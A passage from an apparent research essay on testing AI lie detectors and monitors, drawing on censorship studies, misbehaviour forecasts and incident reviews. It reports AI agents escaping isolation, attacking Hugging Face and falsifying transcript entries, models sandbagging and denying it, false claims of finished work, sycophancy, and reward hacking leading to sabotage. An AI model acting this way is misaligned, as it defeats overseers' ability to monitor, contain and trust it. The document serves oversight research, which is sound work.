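Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detectors on the untreated models' answers. They counted an answer as truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, mentioned more than half the facts and contradicted none. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half the facts. They left out answers that met neither definition, which made the test easier than real use.

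| Detector | Sensitivity, 32B | False-positive rate, 32B | Sensitivity, 8B | False-positive rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| The model judges the answer as if another model wrote it | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| The model is asked whether its last answer was inaccurate | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Probe on activations | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |

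The second row is the most encouraging. A model that has just given the official account of Tiananmen will usually call that account inaccurate if it appears to come from someone else. But when asked about its own answers, the smaller model said they were untruthful more often when they were truthful than when they were not.

The probe's results show that a false-positive rate can transfer badly. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. If they kept that threshold for the test, as they appear to have done, the false-positive rate rose to 43% on truthful answers from the larger model but only to 3% on those from the smaller one. A developer who had measured the rate only on ordinary chat would have had no warning of the increase.

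A probe can also work less well when the model changes but the data stay the same. Casademunt and colleagues first reproduced an earlier result on Llama 3.3 70B, in which a probe trained on pairs of instructions to be truthful or false separated honest from deceptive role-play with an AUROC of 0.96. On the two Qwen models, their best results were 0.79 and 0.82, although they tried ten versions of the instructions at every layer. Wang and colleagues applied much the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got 0.70, or at best 0.82 when they used only the last token of each reply.

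### What carried over to larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then took the two best methods that don't need access to a model's weights and applied them to three much larger Chinese models. The table shows the percentage of facts each model revealed over ten answers.

| Model | Untreated | Next-token completion | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26 | 61 | 50 |
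| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26 | 87 | 92 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40 | 81 | 67 |

Both methods helped every model, and they helped the three large models at least as much as the small ones. This counts as successful transfer because the researchers had chosen both the questions and the methods before they turned to the larger models. The result shows that a method can carry over from one censored model to another, perhaps because their developers trained them to censor in similar ways, but not that it carries over to models that hide something else.

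### Limits of the censorship case

The choice of questions affects which methods do well. Casademunt and colleagues point out that they could have picked questions the models always refuse. They expect that abliteration, which removes refusals, would then have easily done best. Saying that one method is "better on censored models" can therefore mislead unless the claim specifies the questions. The questions they used also don't represent what people ask these models, so the measured rates can't be applied to real conversations.

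The facts came from another language model, and the same Gemini model both checked them and graded the answers. If Gemini has a fact wrong, it could approve the false version and then mark down answers that contradict it. This is probably rare for well-known historical events. But the smaller Qwen model may never have learned some of the facts, in which case a false answer is a mistake rather than a lie. Even after honesty fine-tuning, Qwen contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them.

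It is also hard to say what the models believe. A model trained on both Chinese and Western accounts of Xinjiang can produce either without believing it. When it continues the words "Unbiased AI:", it may be writing what such a character would say. Its judgments of quoted answers are better evidence, because it labels the official account inaccurate without being given a character to play. These judgments suggest that the models usually regard the official account as false, but the smaller model also rejected 29% of truthful answers, so the judgments can't establish what the models believe on every question.

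The study also lacks a good comparison model. GPT-4.1-mini is uncensored, but it differs from Qwen in almost every other way. The researchers considered a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers but dropped it because it told far fewer falsehoods than R1. That difference could have made it a useful comparison, since a detector that flagged both models equally often would probably be responding to something other than falsehoods.

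Finally, censorship differs from a hidden goal because the developer wants it, the public knows about it, and it appears whenever someone raises one of a few subjects. A model with a hidden goal might show no sign of it on any subject an auditor thinks to ask about. Casademunt and colleagues also say that the censorship may be relatively weak, which would explain why simple methods get past it.

### Setting the planted and natural results side by side

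A team that has tested several methods on planted models can check whether the methods work equally well on the censored models. Two earlier studies tried many of the same methods.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep a secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed encoded instructions but denied knowing what they meant. A third had learned from its training examples that the user was a woman, or in some versions a man, and tailored its advice accordingly while denying that it knew. The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret about as well as an ordinary model that had the same information in its prompt. They then gave a smaller model the results of each elicitation method and had it guess the secret.

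Starting the assistant's reply and starting the user's next message were the best methods. With either one, the smaller model correctly guessed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but it did much worse on the secret word. Methods that read the activations helped less, and adding random noise to the activations (fuzzing) helped very little.

In the second study, Wang and colleagues used five test settings. Honesty fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%.

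| Method | Planted secrets (Cywiński and colleagues) | Five dishonest settings (Wang and colleagues) | Censored Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant prefill | One of the two best | Not ranked alone | Moderate help |
| User prefill | One of the two best | Surprisingly good | Worst of eight, and harmful |
| Examples in the prompt | Little help | Best kind of prompt | First on the 32B, fifth on the 8B |
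| Honesty fine-tuning | Not tested | Best | Seventh on the 32B, first on the 8B |
| Steering | Not tested | Worse than simple prompts | Third on the 32B, fourth on the 8B |
| Fuzzing | Little help | Little help, except in one setting | Little help |
| Sparse autoencoder | Some help | Not ranked | No clear help |

Fuzzing was again among the weakest methods. Assistant prefill still helped, though much less than on the planted secrets. User prefill went from one of the best methods to the worst, and a team that chose it because of its results on the planted secrets would have made the models less honest.

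Cywiński and colleagues had good reason to expect user prefill to work, because they had trained their models to keep secrets when speaking as the assistant, and a model writing the user's side might not apply that training. But Casademunt and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model usually wrote only a few words as the user, while the larger one finished the user's message and then answered it as the assistant, with the usual censorship. The kind of secret probably matters too, since a user's message can easily reveal a single word or a gender, but an account of a protest needs several sentences.

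Results from prompting with examples are harder to compare because the three teams used different examples. Cywiński and colleagues showed their models an assistant that gave away other people's secrets. Wang and colleagues used 128 examples about hidden instructions, and Casademunt and colleagues used 16 truthful answers to general questions. Anyone claiming transfer should specify the actual prompt, because the label "few-shot prompting" makes these methods look more alike than they are.

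Even among models with planted behaviours, the ranking of methods was not stable. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their model types without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made methods that read the activations look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The final version used ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret, and the advantage shrank. Wang and colleagues found that fuzzing worked extremely well on their password-locked model, which does badly at mathematics without a password, but generally did not help with the others. A team that tested only password-locked models would have ranked fuzzing far too high.

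Some planted models may also not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. *Did you lie?* points out that this makes both the successes and the failures of lie detectors on them hard to interpret. If a detector fails on a planted model but succeeds on a censored one, the cause may be the planted model rather than the detector.

### The ranking of lie detectors held up better

One result does recur across planted and unplanted cases: models identify their false statements better when they aren't asked about themselves. Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.82 by quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they were false. This worked better than asking in a follow-up question whether it had just said anything inaccurate. On the censored models, quoting the answer also worked better than asking for a confession. Hopkins and colleagues, who put unmodified open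 models under pressure to lie, found that models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

These three studies used different models and different kinds of lie, so it seems reasonable to expect quoting to beat confession on the next model too. This expectation covers only the ranking of the two methods, not how sensitive either will be. It may also hold mainly for lies about facts, where the model can compare the quoted statement with its stored knowledge. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to inspect the cause of its own answer. If so, no way of asking will make it report that cause reliably.

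Honesty fine-tuning transferred less well as an aid to lie detection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88. But on the censored models, it raised the smaller model's balanced accuracy from 83% to 86%, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the larger model's from 86% to 80%.

### Why a short ranking proves little

A team may want a single number for how well a ranking carried over. Kendall's tau, a common choice, compares every pair of methods. If a pair is in the same order in both rankings, it counts as an agreement, and otherwise as a disagreement:

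tau = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five methods make ten pairs, so if the rankings disagree on two pairs, tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a random order would score at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 disagree with a given ranking on at most two pairs.

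Wang and colleagues and Casademunt and colleagues tested only four of the same methods: honesty fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, steering and fuzzing. Wang and colleagues' results roughly support that order, from best to worst, except that fuzzing succeeded on the password-locked model. In Casademunt and colleagues' results on Qwen3-32B, examples came first, then steering, honesty fine-tuning and fuzzing. Two of the six pairs changed places, which gives a tau of 0.33. A random order would do at least as well 38% of the time. On the smaller model, only steering and examples changed places, and their scores differed by just 0.1 points. Tau is 0.67, and a random order would do at least as well 17% of the time.

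Method rankings can also differ between two natural cases. For the eight methods in the first table, the rankings on the two Qwen models differ on 10 of 28 pairs, for a tau of 0.29. A random order would agree at least that well about 20% of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from honesty fine-tuning, which ranked seventh on one model and first on the other. Without it, tau rises to 0.62. Since two censored models from the same family agree this loosely, results on a planted model are unlikely to predict the ranking on both.

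A longer list would help, because with eight methods a tau of 0.57 or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But a team choosing between two methods would do better to compare those two directly on several natural cases and look at the size of the difference. Tau counts the 28-point gap between few-shot prompting and user prefill on Qwen3-32B the same as the 0.3-point gap between a system prompt and honesty fine-tuning.

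### Partly natural cases

Two of Wang and colleagues' five settings, MASK's role-play prompts and Harm Pressure's multiple-choice questions, use the publicly released Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nobody trained the model to lie for research, but the researchers chose the situations and, in Harm Pressure, forced it to start its reply with an open bracket so that it couldn't refuse.

The suite therefore allows a small comparison of planted and unplanted dishonesty by one team using the same methods. Their best method reached an honesty rate of about 80% or more in both settings with the ordinary Claude and in one of the three with planted dishonesty, the model that follows encoded instructions. It recovered only 58% of the password-locked model's lost performance. It made the least progress on the model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, where honesty fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting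 10%. Within this suite, what the model was lying about seems to have mattered more than whether researchers had planted the lie. Honest answers were hardest to get from the only model that was lying about its own goal, which is the case most like the one auditors worry about.

Wang and colleagues also found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to correct multiple-choice answers, and used it to build a detector that scored perfectly on Harm Pressure. That detector would be useless on lies that aren't multiple-choice answers, so a detector that scores well on a natural case can be just as narrow as one that scores well on a testbed.

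*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) mixes planted and natural behaviour in a different way. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. The researchers first taught a model about such tricks, through invented documents or its prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic uses for its production models. The model learned to cheat in them. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as attempting sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

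The training environments and the reward for cheating were real, but the researchers used invented documents to give the model the knowledge that made cheating likely. A detector might respond to traces of those documents. A team could check by also testing the detector on a copy of the model that learned about the tricks only from its prompt, and on another that was trained on the documents but in environments where it couldn't cheat. If the detector flags the first copy but not the second, it is probably responding to the cheating or its consequences.

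### Other cases, and what an accident could offer

Several real models have been caught making false statements or hiding things without any such preparation. Casademunt and colleagues mention that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't check, and that o3 falsely claimed to have finished tasks. Cywiński and colleagues mention that o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and later denied it. The table grades these cases on three of the four conditions. It leaves out whether anyone tuned the method on the case, because that depends on the method.

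| Case | Arose without planting | Independent source | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored Qwen models | Yes | Mostly, though the facts came from another model | An uncensored model, but a poor match |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 under Harm Pressure | Mostly, though researchers chose the prompts | The model's answers to neutral questions | The same model, asked neutrally |
| Reward hacking in production environments | Partly, since researchers supplied the knowledge | The code shows the cheating | A copy that could not cheat |
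| o3's claims of finished work | Yes | A record of its actions | o3 on tasks it did finish |
| Early Opus 4.5's invented report | Yes | The search record shows the falsehood, but not what the model knew | Other versions, which only Anthropic has |
| o3's deliberate failure | Mostly, though the evaluation was fictional | Its score when it has no reason to fail | The same model in that situation |

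The two cases in which o3 and Opus 4.5 made false reports are the most natural, but each consists of a handful of incidents rather than a set of labelled examples. Outsiders also can't trace the incidents to a cause because they don't have the training data.

A training accident with a documented cause could meet all four conditions. Suppose a developer finds that for two weeks a faulty grader rewarded its coding model for saying it had run tests, whether or not it had. The training record shows what went wrong and when. A model doesn't always learn what it was rewarded for, so the developer also needs to check logs of the model's actions to see whether it now makes false reports. A version saved just before the fault can serve as the comparison. If the developer then runs detectors finished before anyone knew of the fault, nobody can have tuned them on it.

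To use such an accident, the developer has to keep the model versions from before and after the fault instead of deleting the bad one. It should also run the detectors before telling the people who build them what happened. Any two versions separated by two weeks of training will differ in many ways, so the developer should also run the detectors on a second pair, separated by two weeks of training without a fault. A detector that reacts equally strongly to both pairs is only detecting that the model has changed.

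This would still be a test on false reports about software tests. Nobody yet has a well-documented natural case of a model that concealed a long-term goal. Such models may not exist yet, or they may exist and have gone unnoticed. The detectors that could tell us which is true still can't be validated without such a case.

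## Checking earlier claims after release and after incidents

Some of the labels a team lacks before a release become available afterwards. Once people are using a model, its developer can count how often it misbehaves, and after a serious failure investigators can often establish what the model did. The developer can then compare this evidence with what its methods had indicated beforehand, either by scoring a forecast recorded before the release or by going back over old results after an incident.

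### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

OpenAI published a test of such forecasts in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often a new model would misbehave by running it on conversations that users had already had with an older one:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
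2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet named.
4. A grader, which was another language model with fixed instructions, counted how many replies showed each known kind. This rate was the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader did the same count on real conversations with the new model.

The researchers call this deployment simulation. Because the prompts come from real users, they give the model few signs that it is being tested. When asked to pick out transcripts that came from tests, GPT-5.2 picked 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones. It picked at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary evaluations.

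The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. It left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so its results apply only to ordinary ChatGPT use.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind to the outcome. The researchers registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they registered new figures from an improved simulation on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. A stricter developer would score the first version, but here both versions lead to the same conclusion on the main comparison.

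### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

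The researchers had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was more useful where rates did change, coming closer to the truth in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The table shows four of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
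|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows a success, because a developer that assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase in lying about tools.

The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. These tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or violence. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the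 tests predicted no change. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change by that much, and over all 27 cases the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall to less than a sixth of its earlier level. The rate tripled instead, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

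To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own real conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. If the simulation had reproduced production perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Other developers can use this check to distinguish errors caused by a badly built simulation from those caused by a change in users.

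Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because their responses depend on files and websites that may have changed. For coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools. The realism win rate, here how often a judge mistook a simulated session for the real one, was 11.6% at first. It rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

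### Using one grader for the forecast and the outcome

The same grader scored both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison tests whether the developer can predict what the grader will flag. It can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader misses.

Suppose a model lies about its tools 400 times per 100,000 replies, and the grader detects half of these lies. The simulation forecasts 200, the developer counts 200 after release with the same grader, and the forecast looks perfect. It would also look perfect if the grader detected none of the lies, because both figures would be zero.

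False alarms can have the same effect, especially for rare misbehaviour. The grader flagged violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 7,300 would produce this rate even if the model never wrote anything violent. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier work, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

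They also point out that graders often need the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. If a later model deceived users just as often but stopped writing down its plans, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall. The developer would then wrongly conclude that deception had decreased and that its forecast was correct. To notice the mistake, it would need labels from another source, such as records of what the tools returned.

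The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. It found none in real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers concluded that no new kind occurs more than about three times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence that it is this sensitive comes from a test on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, in which it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with that model. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking, and it was fairly common.

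Simulations will usually miss rare disasters. For example, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not occur in a simulation of one million.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's method directly because they have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of the conversations. The researchers graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with real-world rates.

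The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell common failures from rare ones, but usually not to tell whether a rate had doubled.

GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. Old prompts can therefore expose a failure that is new to the model. But for the six categories most closely connected with tool-using agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, unlike a long coding session. One of the six categories is falsely claiming to have finished work,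 so the coding-assistant team from the opening example would learn little from WildChat about false reports of software tests.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a reader needs to know that a model has doubts to see that it is hiding them.

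Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in WildChat replies from 15 models by four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, the automated auditor that invents high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as giving in to users too easily. If the second is right, the agreement is a reason to trust Petri's overall score less as a measure of dangerous behaviour.

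### How to review an incident

A forecast covers misbehaviour that a developer thought to count. An incident can expose something it didn't think of, but the review has to be planned with some care if it is to test the developer's methods. It should go as follows:

1. **Preserve the model and the records.** The developer keeps the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the logs, and the detectors as they were before the incident.
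2. **List every earlier claim that bore on the failure.** This includes reassuring results, warnings and decisions that no action was needed. If the developer lists only the warnings, its methods will look better than they were.
3. **Rerun the old methods on the incident mixed with matched ordinary cases.** The ordinary cases should resemble the incident in everything except the failure, such as the type of task and the length of the session.
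4. **Keep the analysts blind.** The people who judge the results should not know which cases come from the incident.
5. **Count hits, misses and false alarms.** The developer reports all three, for each method.

Suppose users of the coding assistant discover in November that it has been claiming to have run tests that it did not run. The team finds 40 such sessions and adds 200 honest ones of similar length and difficulty. If the October detector flags 28 of the 40 and 10 of the 200, its sensitivity on these cases is 70% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

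### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the results had looked good both in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

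None of the listed earlier claims was about sycophancy. OpenAI was not relying on a sycophancy detector, so the incident doesn't refute the claim that some such detector works on real models. It does show that a model can pass all its tests when they leave out the property that matters. The user trial may even have made the sycophantic model look better, since people can like being flattered.

Expert testing looks like the one method that worked, but we need to know how often the testers have had such doubts. If they had the same doubts about eight of the last ten updates and seven of those eight turned out fine, their doubts would be little evidence of a problem with the eighth. OpenAI could check this if it kept the testers' comments on earlier updates.

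It could also run a sycophancy test on the versions from just before and just after the update, and on other pairs of consecutive versions for comparison. The test should predate April 2025, because someone who writes a new test after reading the flattering replies will naturally write one that catches them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they exchanged messages through shared software, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

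OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had warning signs for two months before the Hugging Face break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in the shared software when they couldn't complete their tasks as intended. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden use of the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared software, and responders found that someone had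 gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The incident seems to have refuted two claims implied by OpenAI's decisions, that the June test could safely continue and that the July repairs were sufficient. Both claims were about containment rather than the models' goals. OpenAI had mostly used its monitors of written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research runs like these, so a review of those monitors would have had little to score.

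Knowing which warnings mattered can make them look clearer than they were at the time. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI could measure how clear the June alert was by mixing it with 50 other alerts from the same month and asking security staff from elsewhere which tests they would stop. If most would stop the test that triggered the June alert and few other tests, the staff on call made an avoidable mistake. If they would stop half of all the tests, the alert was hard to tell from routine ones.

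After the incident, OpenAI ran one of its product safeguards, a model that reviews risky actions, on some of the agents' records. In preliminary experiments, the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI also says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

These claims are about hits, and they are much weaker evidence without a count of false alarms on similar runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor raised an alarm on 1% of 30,000 ordinary runs, staff would have had 300 false alarms to review, and they might have dismissed the real one, as they did in June. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the incident, so a success by the new monitor doesn't test OpenAI's earlier claims. If the monitor's developers used the incident to improve it, the result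 is also partly circular.

A monitor's score would depend heavily on which ordinary runs were used for comparison. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If the comparison runs were mostly on solvable tasks, a monitor could score well just by detecting that an agent was stuck. The comparison runs should therefore come from agents that were equally stuck but did nothing wrong.

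The two reports describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI was not actually running such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

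A log of the agents' actions can't show which motive they had, since either would explain a search through Hugging Face's data. METR relied on the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. That is good evidence here because the agents discussed their plans very openly, including their plans to mislead the scorer. Because they were so open, investigators can use this incident to test a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but hardly to test a method for finding goals that a model never writes down.

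METR also describes several weaknesses in its evidence:

- The investigators could read only a small part of the material and left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These analysts made mistakes and often took the side of the agent they were reading about.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The automated search for such entries missed some that the investigators knew about. Records of actions are usually the best source of labels, but not when the model can edit them.
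- OpenAI had shut down the main research model and restricted access to it, so METR could not question it or run it again.

The last point matters most for working out the agents' motive. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, agents that already know how it works should have much less reason to attack. OpenAI could test this by running the preserved model in a sealed imitation of the same environment and truthfully telling half the copies that the scorer checks only the answer. If both groups attacked equally often, METR's explanation would be much less plausible.

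Every review should copy METR's check for whether its main set of transcripts had missed important agents. The set came from a simple text search, which might have missed some, so the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this, they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But the set consists almost entirely of agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so investigators can use it to study how those agents behaved, but not how they differed from the thousands that never joined.

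METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from millions of earlier runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This makes it plausible that training encouraged the behaviour, but only a comparison with a model trained without those rewards could show how much. METR had earlier proposed that outside investigators trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation like this to take weeks or months.

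### The failures that nobody hears about

Both kinds of check can make a detector look far better than it is if the developer counts only the failures it knows about. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 conversations and the detector catches 40. The developer learns of five more in some other way, perhaps from a user complaint, but never finds out about the remaining 55. It therefore reports a sensitivity of 40 out of 45, or 89%, when the true figure is 40%.

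Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive examination mainly to patients who test positive on a cheaper test, so most of the cases the cheaper test misses are never diagnosed. The table shows how this bias would affect three detectors if, as in the example, one in twelve of the cases each one misses were discovered.

| Cases caught out of 100 | Missed cases that come to light | Apparent sensitivity |
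|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 57% |
| 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 80 | 1.7 | 98% |

Even a detector that misses nine out of ten cases appears to catch more than half. The developer can correct this figure by waiting only if the missed cases are eventually discovered.

Incidents can also distort the estimate in the other direction. If a detector stops 95 sabotage attempts and misses five, only those five become incidents. A reviewer who looked only at incidents would conclude that the detector never works.

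### Investigating cases that the detector did not flag

The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of the conversations that the detector passed as harmless. Suppose the 100 bad conversations are among 10,000, and the detector flags 100, 40 of them correctly. That leaves 9,900 unflagged conversations, of which 60 are bad. If the developer investigates 1,000 of these at random, it should find about six bad ones. From those six, it can estimate that the 9,900 include about 59 bad conversations, which gives a sensitivity of 40 out of 99, or about 40%.

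This estimate is rough because the sample contains only six bad conversations, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 24% to 65%. But the whole interval is well below 89%, so the sample is large enough to expose the error. A sample of 100 would be too small. It would contain no bad conversations 55% of the time, and the developer might take this as confirmation that its detector misses nothing.

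Investigating 1,000 conversations is a lot of work. The developer can reduce it by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, then weighting each case to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample should still include a good number of conversations with very low scores, because if the detector misses some kind of deception entirely, the examples will be among them.

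The investigators also need evidence that could reveal a failure, such as the coding assistant's logs. Such evidence may not exist for a hidden goal, in which case a random sample gives only an upper limit on the detector's sensitivity.

### When the model has changed since the test

An incident may involve a different model from the one the developer tested. GPT-4o kept its name after an update made it flattering, so a good result on the earlier version did not cover the later one. Instructions and safeguards can also change how a model behaves. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Findings from the research runs therefore can't be applied to the products, or the other way round.

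The developer should run the old detector on both the model version it originally tested and the version involved in the incident. If the detector finds nothing in the tested version but flags the later one, the original result may have been right, and the mistake was to rely on it after the model changed. If it finds nothing in either, it probably can't detect this kind of failure. Developers can make this comparison only if they save old versions and record which version each result came from.

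Rates of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that they often varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. So when a forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the developer should check whether the real rate was steady before blaming the forecast.

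### Learning from a handful of incidents

Serious incidents are still rare, and one that involves many agents tells us less about a monitor than the number of agents suggests. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they mostly ran on the same model, worked on the same test and read each other's messages. A monitor that caught 650 of them should therefore be counted as catching one incident. Even catching three out of three independent incidents would be weak evidence, just as it is weak evidence that Anthropic's auditors identified three saboteurs.

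Developers can get more cases by reviewing near misses. OpenAI had at least two before the break-in, the June alert and the July outage, and it could have reviewed both using the same five steps as for a full incident. A developer that routinely reviews near misses will collect cases much faster, including some failures that its detector caught early, which a list of public disasters leaves out. It should define "near miss" in advance, because otherwise people will tend to remember the ones that their favourite method caught.
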